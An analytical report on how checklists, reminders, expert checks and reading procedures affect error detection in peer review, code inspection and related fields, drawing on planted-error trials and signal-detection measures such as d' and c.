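# Whether checklists, incentives and adversarial reviewer roles raise error detection

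## What counts as better error detection?

In error checking, someone examines finished work to find what is wrong with it. Peer reviewers examine research papers before a journal publishes them, auditors examine company accounts, software engineers inspect one another's code, and radiologists read scans for signs of disease. AI companies pay raters to judge their systems' outputs, and use those judgments for training and testing. All of these checkers miss errors.

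The best counts of how many errors reviewers catch come from medical journals, which have run experiments on their own reviewers. In a 1998 trial, Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on about two of the eight on average. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey that covers several such trials, reports that 16% of them found none. It also describes a trial in which 203 reviewers caught roughly a third of ten major errors, and 68% missed that the paper's conclusions did not follow from its results. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a similar result for BMJ reviewers, who caught an average of 2.58 of nine major errors.

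Institutions have tried several ways to raise the share of errors found, and five of them have a body of evidence behind them. A checklist changes where checkers look. One example is CONSORT, in use since 1996, which *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes as a minimum set of recommendations for reporting randomised trials. Training in skepticism changes what checkers know, especially which signs should make them doubt a document that looks fine. Paying for errors found changes how hard checkers try. The ERROR project, according to *Pandora's Box* (2024), pays reviewers a fee for each psychology paper they check and a bonus for any errors they find. Assigning an opponent, or devil's advocate, is meant to get problems reported that people might otherwise be afraid to raise, since objecting is that person's job. An independent second reviewer adds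 another person who looks, without changing what the first checker does.

### Planting errors

To test whether checklists, incentives or adversarial reviewer roles improve error detection, researchers need to know how many errors a document contains, but in real work nobody knows this number. They therefore usually take a document believed to be sound, insert a known number of errors, give it to checkers and measure the share of these errors that they report.

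*The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) traces the technique of planting faults to software engineering, where Mills used it in 1972 to estimate how many faults remained in a program. Suppose one engineer plants 20 faults, and a colleague finds 10 of them along with 15 original faults. The colleague is finding about half of the faults, so the program probably had about 30 original faults, of which 15 remain.

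That estimate assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as natural ones, and the main weakness of the method is that they may not be, because someone chose them. Aurigemma and Panko tested the assumption with 44 spreadsheets that business students had built from a written problem, which contained 97 accidental errors. Other students, inspecting the sheets unaided, found 56% of the errors, about the rate that people achieve with planted ones. Two error-flagging programs gave a useful flag in only about 0.5% of the opportunities, although earlier studies had reported that such software found 50% to 80% of planted errors. Most of the natural errors were planning errors, in which the student had the wrong formula in mind and typed it correctly, so nothing in the cell looked odd. The experimenters in the earlier studies had mostly planted the kinds of error that the programs were built to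 catch.

Planted faults can also be harder to detect than real ones. *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared a program containing 38 real faults with seven programs in which engineers had planted faults by hand, using machine-generated faults in all eight as a common yardstick. The hand-planted faults were harder to detect, even though the engineers had aimed for realism.

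Test designers partly choose how hard the errors are to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first batch was too easy to be useful for comparing them, so Litvak made the task harder by deleting passages as well as altering them. In the final version, seven of the 100 errors were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) set difficulty explicitly by planting errors at three levels of severity, from a flipped sign on a minor term to percentages that add up to more than 100. Detection rose with severity for nearly every system. Other designers choose errors for reasons that have little to do with how often they occur. For example, *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, a trial on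 teaching young doctors to review, planted ten errors per manuscript to match a curriculum in statistics and research methods.

A figure such as "two of eight" is therefore weak evidence of how many real errors reviewers miss. Such figures are better evidence of whether a measure helps. If an experimenter gives the same doctored paper to two randomly chosen groups, and only one group has a checklist, both groups face the same unrepresentative errors, so a difference in how many they find is still evidence of the checklist's effect. This comparison is less informative when the measure matches the planted errors too closely. A checklist with an item on randomisation will help reviewers with a paper whose randomisation the experimenter has spoiled, but that result is little evidence that the checklist helps with errors that neither its author nor the experimenter thought of.

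### Where errors get lost

Correcting an error in a document takes four steps, and the process can fail at any of them. The checker may never look at the passage containing the error, may look but not recognise it, or may recognise it but not report it. If the checker does report the error, it may still go uncorrected.

Radiology has the best data on the first steps, because eye tracking can record where a reader looked. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes work by Kundel and Nodine on radiologists who searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. In about 30% of the misses, the radiologist's gaze never landed on the nodule. In another 25%, it landed there for less than 600 milliseconds, which Kundel and Nodine counted as a failure to recognise the nodule. In the remaining 45%, the radiologist looked for longer but still didn't report it,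 which they took as a wrong decision about something the radiologist had noticed. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* points out that different abnormalities take different times to recognise, so the 600-millisecond cutoff separates the second and third groups only roughly, though it doesn't affect the first. It is far from certain that these figures apply to other kinds of checking, but if they do, a measure that only steers attention could recover at most about a third of the misses.

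The third step is easy to overlook in peer review. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor at Oxford, was an unwitting subject of one of the BMJ's experiments (Greenhalgh and Wells, letters to *Times Higher Education*). She told the editors that the paper had a number of fatal flaws, listed three and offered to supply a fuller list, but they never asked for it. She suspects that many reviewers did the same, dismissing the paper in a paragraph and going back to work. If she is right, the low counts in these trials partly measure how much reviewers bother to write down. However, her account is one person's recollection, and it can't explain the reviewers who listed no flaws.

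Software can also find an error and then fail to report it. *ProReviewer* (2026) presents an AI system that reviews papers while keeping a log of its investigation. On 115 papers with one planted error each, the system's reviews mentioned 27% of the errors. The system had recorded some of the others in its log but left them out of the final review.

Auditing researchers include reporting in their definition of good work. In *Measuring audit quality*, Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng cite DeAngelo's 1981 definition of audit quality: the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it, which is zero for an auditor who finds every breach but reports none.

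The probabilities of success at each step multiply, which limits what any single measure can do. If each of the four steps succeeds for four out of five of the errors that reach it, about 41% of errors are corrected. Making one step perfect would raise this to only 51%. Most planted-error trials stop at the third step, because they score the checker's report and do not track what an editor or author does with it.

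### Better judgment or a lower threshold

A checker's sensitivity is the share of real errors that the checker reports. Sensitivity alone is a poor measure of skill, since a checker who called every sentence of a paper wrong would score 100%. Skill also depends on specificity, the share of sound items that the checker leaves alone. A false alarm is a report of an error where there is none, and the false-alarm rate is 100% minus the specificity.

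Two quite different things drive both numbers. One is discrimination, how well the checker can tell errors from sound items. The other is the reporting threshold, how much suspicion the checker needs before reporting. Signal-detection theory, a branch of psychology, separates them. It assumes that every item arouses some amount of suspicion. Sound items arouse varying amounts around a low average, errors arouse varying amounts around a higher one, and the checker reports whatever exceeds the threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, in which the hit rate is another name for sensitivity:

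d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% of it lies below a point one standard deviation up, so z(84%) is roughly 1, and z(16%) is roughly −1. The first result, d', measures discrimination: it is the distance between the two averages, in units of their spread, and a checker who guesses scores 0. The second, c, locates the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. A positive c means a cautious checker, who reports only when fairly sure. (Psychologists often call d' "sensitivity" as well, which is a standing source of confusion.)

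An invented example shows why the distinction matters. A checker reviews 100 items, 10 with an error and 90 without. Working as usual, the checker finds 5 of the errors and raises 9 false alarms. The employer then tries two measures, A and B, separately.

| | Errors found (of 10) | False alarms (of 90) | Sensitivity | Specificity | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As usual | 5 | 9 | 50% | 90% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
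| Measure A | 7 | 3 | 70% | 97% | 2.36 | 0.65 |
| Measure B | 7 | 20 | 70% | 78% | 1.29 | 0.12 |

For measure A, z(70%) is 0.52 and z(3/90) is −1.83, so d' is about 2.36. Discrimination has nearly doubled and the threshold has hardly changed. Under measure B, discrimination is unchanged and the checker is just more willing to report errors. An experimenter who counted only the errors found would record the same improvement for both measures, from five to seven.

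Measure A produces 10 reports, 7 of them right. Measure B produces 27, and somebody has to check them all to find the same 7. Its two extra errors came with 11 extra false alarms. False alarms waste time, and people sometimes act on them and spoil sound work. Aurigemma and Panko mention a 2005 study by Galletta and colleagues in which students with a grammar checker wrote less grammatical papers than students without one, because they took its bad advice.

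Measure B may still be worth using. Where a missed tumour can kill a patient, finding two more could justify 11 needless follow-up scans. But telling checkers to report anything doubtful might have much the same effect for free, so a measure that takes money or time should do better than that instruction.

Both patterns also occur in real data. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that a training session on telling AI-generated images from real ones raised analysts' d' by 0.36. The threshold moved only slightly, and that shift could have been chance. This is the pattern of measure A on a smaller scale.

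Threshold shifts are common when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found 58% of targets when half the displays contained one and 40% when a tenth did, while their false alarms fell from 2% to 0.4%. The d' calculated from those averages is about 2.3 when targets were common and 2.4 when they were rare, while c rises from 0.9 to 1.5. The searchers could still tell targets from clutter as well when targets were rare, but they needed stronger evidence before reporting one. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* reports that discrimination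 did get worse with rare targets, but very little compared with the change in threshold.

A paper with nine major errors, as in a planted-error trial, has unusually many. In cancer screening and airport baggage checks, well under 1% of cases contain a target, as Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. If reviewers respond to rarity as searchers do, they may be more reluctant to report errors in ordinary work than in the trials.

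For research papers, d' is hard to calculate. A manuscript does not divide into 90 sound items and 10 faulty ones, and it usually has flaws of its own, so a comment that matches no planted error may still be correct. For this reason, Litvak did not measure false alarms. The systems that caught more errors also tended to make more comments. Across the ten papers, the best system made 512 comments and the worst made 125. Either better discrimination or a lower threshold for commenting could produce that pattern.

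Zubeldia and colleagues got closer to a false-alarm rate by also running their AI reviewers on clean copies of the papers and having a panel of other models, with some mechanical checks, judge each complaint. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the complaints were clearly false. But the formulas need false complaints as a share of sound items, which can fall while the false share of complaints rises. When one model received longer instructions, its false complaints on machine-learning papers fell from 12 to 9, but its total complaints fell from 131 to 69, so the false share of complaints rose from 9% to 13%. A true false-alarm rate requires a count of sound items, which is available only when a task comes in separate items, such as scans, spreadsheet cells or AI answers that a rater judges one at a time.

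## Do reporting checklists help peer reviewers?

Medical journals have tested CONSORT and other reporting checklists on their own reviewers. These checklists list facts that a research paper must state. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version of CONSORT, which has 30 items for reports of randomised trials, where chance decides which patients get which treatment. Authors must report "who generated the random allocation sequence and the method used" (item 17a), the outcomes they planned to measure, with the exact measurement and time point (item 14), and "all harms or unintended events in each group" (item 27). A related checklist, SPIRIT, sets the minimum contents of a trial protocol, the plan that researchers write before a trial begins. It first appeared in 2013, and *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) revised it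 alongside CONSORT.

These items test whether authors have stated something, not whether it is right. For example, assigning patients to treatments by odd and even birth dates is not random, and a doctor who knows which group comes next can steer patients into it. A trial report that describes this method still meets item 17a, but one that says only that the trial "was randomised" does not, even if the method was flawless. Hopewell and colleagues warn that CONSORT is "not meant to be used as a quality assessment instrument". Item 29, which calls for an interpretation consistent with the results, comes closest to testing correctness.

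A reviewer with a reporting checklist looks for omissions. This can still help expose errors, because an omission may hide an error that the authors may reveal when they have to fill the gap. But most trials of these checklists count only omissions.

Journals that endorse the CONSORT checklist publish more complete reports. Hopewell and colleagues cite a Cochrane review (a systematic summary of medical evidence) of 16,604 trials, in which 25 of 27 checklist items were more complete in endorsing journals. As they note, this doesn't prove that CONSORT is the cause. Journals were slower to refer reviewers to the checklists. *Are Peer Reviewers Encouraged to Use Reporting Guidelines?* (Hirst and Altman, 2012) examined 41 sets of instructions to reviewers and found that only 46% mentioned reporting guidelines.

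### A form that requires an answer

Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, tested COBPeer, an online form based on part of CONSORT. The form covers eight topics, including blinding, harms and trial registration, and lists in bullet points what authors should have stated on each. The reviewer must answer yes or no to every bullet point, and a single "no" marks the whole topic as incomplete. The software then generates a report of what is missing.

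COBPeer also has a ninth question, on switched outcomes. Researchers should enter a trial's primary outcome, its main measure of success, in a public register before they know the results. If they later replace it with an outcome that turned out better, they can make a failed treatment look effective. The reviewer checks for a switch by comparing the paper with the register. This check is closer to error detection than the other eight topics because it covers what the researchers did as well as what they wrote.

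Chauvin and colleagues recruited 119 early-career researchers, most of them physicians, who had never reviewed a trial manuscript. Each completed an online training module, with feedback on practice extracts, and then checked one of 119 reports of randomised trials, as first submitted to one of 24 journals. The team compared their checks with the journals' own reviews of the same manuscripts, an average of 2.5 per manuscript, and counted a topic as flagged if any journal reviewer had raised it. Pairs of experienced systematic reviewers decided which topics were incomplete, counting a gap only if it would be a real barrier to combining the trial's results with those of others.

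On average, the novices classified 6.4 of the nine topics correctly, compared with 5.0 for ordinary review. That difference is modest, but sensitivity and specificity differed much more. The percentages below come from Chauvin and colleagues. The values of d' and c are this report's rough calculations from those percentages, using the formulas given earlier.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | d' | c |
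|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete items, COBPeer | 86% | 61% | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Incomplete items, ordinary review | 20% | 77% | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Switched outcomes, COBPeer | 61% | 77% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Switched outcomes, ordinary review | 11% | 98% | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The novices had a much lower threshold for flagging an item as incomplete than the ordinary reviewers and complained far more often, but they were also much better at telling incomplete items from complete ones. The ordinary reviewers flagged 20% of the incomplete items and 23% of the complete ones, so their comments did not help identify which items were incomplete. About 63% of their complaints were false alarms, compared with 40% of the novices' complaints.

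For switched outcomes, most of the gain came from a lower threshold for reporting a switch. The novices caught 22 of the 36 switches, compared with 4 for ordinary review, but they also raised 19 false alarms on the other 83 manuscripts, compared with 2. It is unclear whether discrimination improved at all, because ordinary review flagged so few manuscripts. Ordinary review's d' would have been about 1.0, the same as COBPeer's, with one fewer false alarm, and about 0.4 with two more.

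The form also worked much better on some topics than on others. On trial registration, the novices caught 16 of 18 incomplete reports and wrongly flagged only 5 of 101 complete ones (a d' of about 2.9). On harms, they caught 69 of 71 incomplete reports but also flagged 44 of the 48 complete ones (a d' of about 0.5). An editor would have learned almost nothing from the harms answers, because the novices flagged nearly every paper.

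The scoring rule probably explains part of this. A topic failed on the form if one bullet point was missing, whereas the systematic reviewers ignored gaps that didn't matter to them, so many of the false alarms may have been real but trivial omissions. Careless marking by the systematic reviewers doesn't explain the false alarms, because when Chauvin and colleagues asked them to look again at all 372 from both groups, they changed their minds about only eight. Some topics were also harder to judge than others. In the training module, the novices got every registration exercise right but only 41% of those on harms. Checking registration only requires finding a number on the page, while judging whether harms are fully described takes some knowledge of trials.

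The study's main weakness is that nobody had asked the ordinary reviewers to check these items. Their silence about an item doesn't mean that they judged it complete, so their d' of −0.1 reflects what they chose to comment on and is a poor measure of their ability. They also had a whole paper to assess, while the novices had a single task, were trained for it, and knew they were in a study. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge all of this. Other differences favoured ordinary review, which had more reviewers per paper and came from journals that endorsed CONSORT. The study is good evidence that trained novices with the form catch many omissions that ordinary review leaves in place, but weak evidence that the form itself made the difference.

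### A reminder by e-mail

Telling the existing reviewers what to check requires fewer resources. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) tested this in two randomised trials, reported in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*. CONSORT-PR covered reports of trials at seven journals, including *The BMJ* and *PLOS ONE*, and SPIRIT-PR covered trial protocols at *BMJ Open*. For a random half of the manuscripts, the editorial office sent the reviewers an extra e-mail that briefly described ten important and often poorly reported items. It asked them to check these items and request whatever was missing. Assessors who didn't know which manuscripts' reviewers had received the reminder then read the published articles.

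The reminder made almost no difference to how completely published articles reported the ten items. In CONSORT-PR, articles adequately reported 69.3% of the items with the reminder and 66.6% without it, a difference of 2.7 points (95% confidence interval −2.6 to 8.0). In SPIRIT-PR, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%, a difference of 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3). The researchers had decided in advance that a worthwhile effect would be one extra item in ten, or 10 points. Both intervals exclude an effect that large, but not a smaller benefit.

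Speich and colleagues also cite a trial by Jones and colleagues that targeted switched outcomes. The journals looked up the registered primary outcome and gave it to the reviewers, but the outcomes in the published papers matched the register no more often than before.

Published articles are an indirect measure of how a reminder affects reviewers, because authors and editors also shape the final text. In *Do peer reviewers comment on reporting items as instructed by the journal?*, Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues (2025) therefore examined the reviewers' reports on 533 of the manuscripts from the two trials. With the reminder, at least one reviewer requested clarification on 21.1% of the ten items, compared with 13.1% without it. This 8.0-point gain fell to 4.2 points when the team counted only requests on manuscripts that the journals later published, and to 2.6 points when they counted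 only requests that the authors had met.

Ramirez and colleagues conclude that rejections and unresponsive authors diluted the effect. The part about rejections is mostly an artefact of the arithmetic. To get 4.2 points, they removed the requests on unpublished manuscripts but still divided by the number of items in all the manuscripts. Their counts allow a calculation for the published papers alone:

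| Share of the ten items, published papers only | With reminder | Without | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers requested clarification | 20.5% | 13.0% | 7.5 points |
| Authors then reported the item adequately | 11.5% | 6.9% | 4.6 points |

By this count, rejections hardly changed the reminder's effect, but authors' failure to fix requested items reduced it by about two fifths. Authors in both groups left a little under half of the requested items inadequate. A gain of 4.6 points is within the confidence intervals of both trials, so the reminder may have had a small benefit that the trials were too small to detect. The benefit could also be smaller than 4.6 points, since authors might have fixed some of those items without being asked.

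Even if authors had met every request, the effect would have been modest, because most reviewers barely acted on the e-mail. They had plenty to point out, since without the reminder a third of the CONSORT items and more than half of the SPIRIT items were still inadequately reported in print. Yet reviewers assigned to get the reminder raised on average only 9.0% of the ten items, less than one item each, compared with 5.6% in the control group. In 53% of the manuscripts in the reminder group, no reviewer mentioned reporting guidelines at all. Late delivery explains little of this, because only 7% of those reviewers had submitted their reports before the e-mail went out. Speich and colleagues suggest that busy, unpaid reviewers may be unwilling to take on another task, and that they may know the guidelines no better than authors do.

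An earlier trial used an even weaker prompt, with a similar result. Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, randomised 129 manuscripts at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal, to review with a checklist, an additional statistical reviewer, both or neither. Reviewers in the checklist groups received a letter with one checklist enclosed and references to other checklists, including CONSORT. Two raters scored each manuscript's reporting before and after review, on a scale from 36 to 180. The checklist added 0.9 points to the average improvement, which could easily be chance, and the statistical reviewer added 5.5.

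The journal never asked the reviewers to return the checklist or report whether they had used it. The trial therefore tested the effect of sending reviewers a checklist and can't show what would happen if they worked through one.

### An expert who does the checking

Journals can also give the checklist to someone whose only job is to apply it. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, tried this at *BMJ Open* with 24 manuscripts, half of them chosen at random for the extra check. Blanco, a PhD student who had worked on reporting guidelines for two years, examined eight core CONSORT items in each paper, using the authors' submitted checklist to find the relevant passages. He then wrote specific requests with examples of good wording, which the editor sent to the authors with the ordinary reviews. One sample request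 was for authors to specify who was blinded, and not just call the trial double-blind.

Among the 18 revised manuscripts, those with the extra check went from an average of 5.0 adequate items out of eight to 7.5, while the others went from 5.5 to 5.9. Six of the nine manuscripts with the extra check reached the maximum score of eight. None of the others rose to eight, although one had started with that score.

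The main analysis also included six rejected manuscripts, and gave each a final score of eight minus its starting score, so that rejecting a badly reported paper counted as a success. The averages were then 7.0 and 5.7, and the adjusted difference was 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). The figures for revised papers are easier to interpret and show a difference in the same direction. The trial was small and used one checker at one journal, but the effect is large compared with that of the reminders. Checking took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript.

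An earlier, larger trial of the same idea had a weaker result. *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (Cobo, Cortés and colleagues, 2011) reported on 92 papers at *Medicina Clínica*. A senior statistician checked 51 of them against the relevant reporting guidelines and sent the authors an average of 13.5 suggestions per paper. Overall quality improved in 43% of these papers, compared with 20% of the rest. However, the average advantage, the trial's primary outcome, was only 0.25 on a five-point scale, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.54. Raters who were not supposed to know which papers had received the extra review guessed correctly for 62% of them, so bias may have inflated even this figure.

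Several differences could explain why Blanco's requests did more. *BMJ Open* required authors to submit a CONSORT checklist, while *Medicina Clínica* did not ask its authors to follow any guideline. Most of the Spanish papers were observational studies, for which the guideline was new. Their authors followed the statistician's suggestions less closely than the ordinary reviewers' suggestions, and some requests, such as explaining how the sample size was chosen, are hard to meet if nobody considered this before the study began. Finally, Blanco's assessors scored the eight items he had checked, whereas the Spanish trial rated overall quality, which may hardly change when authors add a few missing facts.

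Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, pooled the two *Medicina Clínica* trials and concluded that a checklist had no effect on the final manuscript. The pooled estimate was 0.19 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.22 to 0.61). This average is hard to interpret because reviewers in one trial could ignore the checklist, while in the other a statistician applied it to every paper.

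In a later follow-up, *Adherence to reporting guidelines increases the number of citations*, Vilaró, Cortés and colleagues found that papers with both a statistician and a checklist received 43% more citations (confidence interval 3% to 98%). They call the analysis exploratory, and citations are a poor measure of whether anyone caught an error.

### What a required answer adds

The measures with large effects, COBPeer and Blanco's check, both required someone to reach a verdict on every item. The reviewers who received a letter or an e-mail could skip any item without anyone knowing. Unless a form requires an answer, a review may not mention how the researchers concealed the allocation of patients, and the editor then can't tell whether the reviewer checked it and was satisfied or never looked.

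A required answer could also help at other steps. COBPeer's bullet points help a reviewer recognise an omission by naming the facts that should be there. The automatic report addresses the problem Greenhalgh described, that some reviewers notice flaws but don't write them down.

Answering every item is not enough by itself, however. All 24 manuscripts in Blanco and colleagues' trial were submitted with a completed CONSORT checklist, yet before review they met fewer than five of the eight items on average. Authors have a reason to tick the box and move on, and they can enter a page number even if the passage on that page is inadequate. Narrow questions make it harder to pass off an inadequate passage as complete. Hopewell and colleagues have published an expanded version of CONSORT 2025 that breaks each item into bullet points, similar to the model used in COBPeer.

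The required answer may also matter less than the conditions that came with it. The COBPeer novices and Blanco had no other task, and both had preparation that ordinary reviewers lacked. Training alone is an unlikely explanation, since Ramirez and colleagues cite a Cochrane review in which it did little or nothing to improve the quality of peer review, but having a single task could explain a lot. A direct test would randomly assign ordinary reviewers to receive the ten items either in an e-mail or as a form that they must complete before submitting their review. None of these trials made that comparison. The required answer probably accounts for some of the difference, because it removes the easiest way to ignore a checklist, but how much is unknown.

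Forcing an answer also produces more false alarms, as the COBPeer results on harms show. A false alarm about an omission is fairly minor, because the authors can add a sentence or point out that the information is already there. A false report of a switched outcome is more serious because it suggests misconduct, so an editor should compare the paper with the register before passing the report on.

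Checking reporting also takes up reviewers' attention. Blanco and colleagues report that some editors fear reviewers who must do it will comment less on a paper's importance, novelty and relevance. Reviewers might also comment less on errors that no checklist covers, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from the results, but these trials provide little evidence either way. Chauvin and colleagues propose a division of labour that would avoid the problem. Junior reviewers would complete the form first, and senior reviewers would then read the paper without having to check the reporting.

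## Do checklists help people find faults in code and accounts?

Reporting checklists help reviewers notice what a paper leaves out, while software engineers and auditors use checklists to find errors in what is there. An omission is often easy to see once someone names the missing fact, but a faulty line of code can look just like a sound one until the reviewer works out what it does.

In a software inspection, several engineers read a document separately, then meet to pool the faults they found. The document may be code or a requirements specification, which is written before the code and states what the program must do. Most companies either let reviewers read as they like or give them a checklist. Researchers have also tested giving each reviewer a different scenario, which is a written procedure for finding one class of fault.

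Scenarios were developed in response to complaints about checklists. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, point out that a checklist often has too many questions, rarely explains how to answer them and doesn't require reviewers to record how they reached an answer. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, quote the typical item "Are all interfaces clearly defined?", to which a reviewer can answer yes without checking anything.

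### Checklists against scenarios

Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, tested unguided reading, checklists and scenarios on 48 computer science graduate students in 16 teams of three. Each team inspected two specifications, one for a system that monitors water levels in a steam generator and one for a car's cruise control. One specification had 42 known faults and the other had 26, all left by the original writers or accidentally introduced when the experimenters adapted the text. Porter and Votta later repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies.

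Every reviewer received a classification of faults that separated omissions, such as a missing function, from statements that were wrong, redundant or ambiguous. Unguided readers got no further help. Checklist readers also got detailed questions from industrial checklists, and all three members of a team used the same questions. In the scenario teams, one member followed a procedure for finding inconsistent data types, another looked for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous ones. Reviewers had two hours to read each document before their team met.

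Averaging the team results that Porter and Votta list gives these figures:

| Share of known faults that a team reported | Unguided | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (32 inspections) | 37% | 33% | 51% |
| Professionals (12 inspections) | 25% | 16% | 38% |

Scenario teams found the most faults in both groups, and checklist teams found no more than unguided ones. Among the professionals, checklist teams did significantly worse than unguided ones, but that comparison is based on four inspections of each kind. One possible reason is that experienced reviewers already have methods that work for them. *Code Review Comprehension*, a 2025 observational study of expert code reviewers at work, describes their strategies as opportunistic, and a fixed list of questions could interrupt a reviewer who works that way.

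The advantage of scenarios is harder to interpret because scenario reviewers, unlike the others, had both a procedure to follow and separate responsibilities, which made teammates less likely to find the same faults. Division of labour alone could raise a team's total even if no individual read any better. However, Porter and colleagues also found that individual scenario reviewers were better at detecting the faults their scenario covered, and no worse at detecting others. Separate responsibilities can't fully explain this, although a narrower task might. Teams that used scenarios in the first round also had to use them in the second, so the experimenters couldn't rule out that these teams were more able.

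Later results were mixed. Laitenberger and colleagues mention two further student experiments in which scenarios of this type did not do better, perhaps because the students had too many new things to learn at once. A meta-analysis of all five experiments still favoured scenarios, but the estimated effect varied widely between studies. In an experiment by Cheng and Jeffery, students who read without guidance found more faults than students given scenarios based on a program's inputs, outputs and files, though the researchers thought differences in experience had biased the result.

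Basili, Green and colleagues, in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, tested a form of review in which each reviewer takes the role of someone who will depend on the document. A reviewer acting as tester writes tests for every requirement, one acting as developer sketches a design, and one acting as user writes a manual. Each also answers a few questions while working. The tester, for instance, considers whether another requirement would call for a similar test with a contradictory result.

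Suppose a specification requires an alarm to sound when the water gets too high. A reader checking whether the requirements are complete might accept this one, but a reader who has to write a test for it must choose a water level and will notice that the specification doesn't give one.

Basili and colleagues tested the method on volunteers from NASA's software developers, using specifications with 15 to 29 planted faults. They compared it with NASA's usual technique, which was based on a list of concerns built up over the years. The reviewers worked alone, and the researchers then combined their results into simulated teams with one reader in each role. These teams found significantly more of the faults than teams using the usual technique. But everyone used the usual technique first and the new one second, after training, so practice may account for some of the gain.

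Laitenberger and colleagues extended the test to code, with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom working in pairs. Pairs who read from different perspectives found more defects than pairs who used a checklist, and spent less effort per defect. This was a quasi-experiment, without full random assignment, but it is some of the better evidence for the method because the researchers repeated it twice within the study and the participants were professionals.

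A few studies do favour checklists over unguided reading. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) cites one by Oladele and Adedayo, in which undergraduates with a checklist found more issues and raised half as many false alarms, which would mean they were better at telling real faults from sound code. Rong and colleagues also found signs that a checklist helps students to review code. But *Less is More* cites two more experiments, in addition to that of Porter and colleagues, that found no significant difference between checklists and unguided reading. The favourable results come from students, who may have had fewer habits of their own to rely on.

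### Naming the kind of fault

A checklist gives reviewers questions to answer, but it also shows them what kind of fault to look for. Braz and colleagues separated these two effects in an online experiment with 150 participants, most of them professional software engineers. Each participant reviewed the same 160 lines of Java code, which registered new users for a web service and contained two planted security flaws.

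One flaw was that when a database error occurred, the program wrote the failed query, including the user's e-mail address and unencrypted password, to a log file. The other was the use of MD5, an old method of scrambling passwords that attackers can now break.

Braz and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group received no special instructions. A second learned that the researchers were interested in security problems and read a definition of a software vulnerability. The other two received the same information and a checklist. One checklist had 22 items, which the team had condensed from a widely used 78-item list by OWASP, a software security foundation. The other had seven items, all relevant to this piece of code. Both included items related to the two flaws, and the software warned reviewers who tried to finish with items unanswered.

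| Condition | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Told to look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Told, with 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Told, with tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

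The instruction had a very large effect, and neither checklist added significantly to it. The result for the tailored checklist is more informative, because its writers already knew where the flaws were and few real checklists could fit the code so closely.

Braz and colleagues describe reviewers who received the instruction, with or without a checklist, as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability. That figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of probabilities. Of the 117 reviewers in the three instructed groups, 84 found at least one flaw and 33 found none, so the odds of finding one were about 2.5 to 1. In the group without instructions, 8 found a flaw and 25 did not, so the odds were about 0.32 to 1, or one-eighth as high. But 72% of the instructed reviewers found at least one flaw, compared with 24% of the others, so they were about three times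 as likely to do so.

The finding on checklists is less certain than the finding on instructions. Across the two checklist groups, 63% of participants found the use of MD5, compared with 61% of those who had only the instruction. A rough 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −16 to 21 percentage points, so a checklist could still have a useful benefit or do real harm. Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 never finished it, and those who did may have been unusually careful. The four groups ended up similar in size, however, so there is little sign that the checklists led many more people to drop out than the other conditions did.

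The experiment also can't show how much of the instruction's effect came from making reviewers better at telling flawed code from sound code. Everyone reviewed code with two real flaws in it, and the results cover only whether reviewers found them. The instruction may also have led reviewers to expect flaws and so to report them on weaker evidence. Testing a second version of the code without the flaws would have shown how many false alarms the instruction caused.

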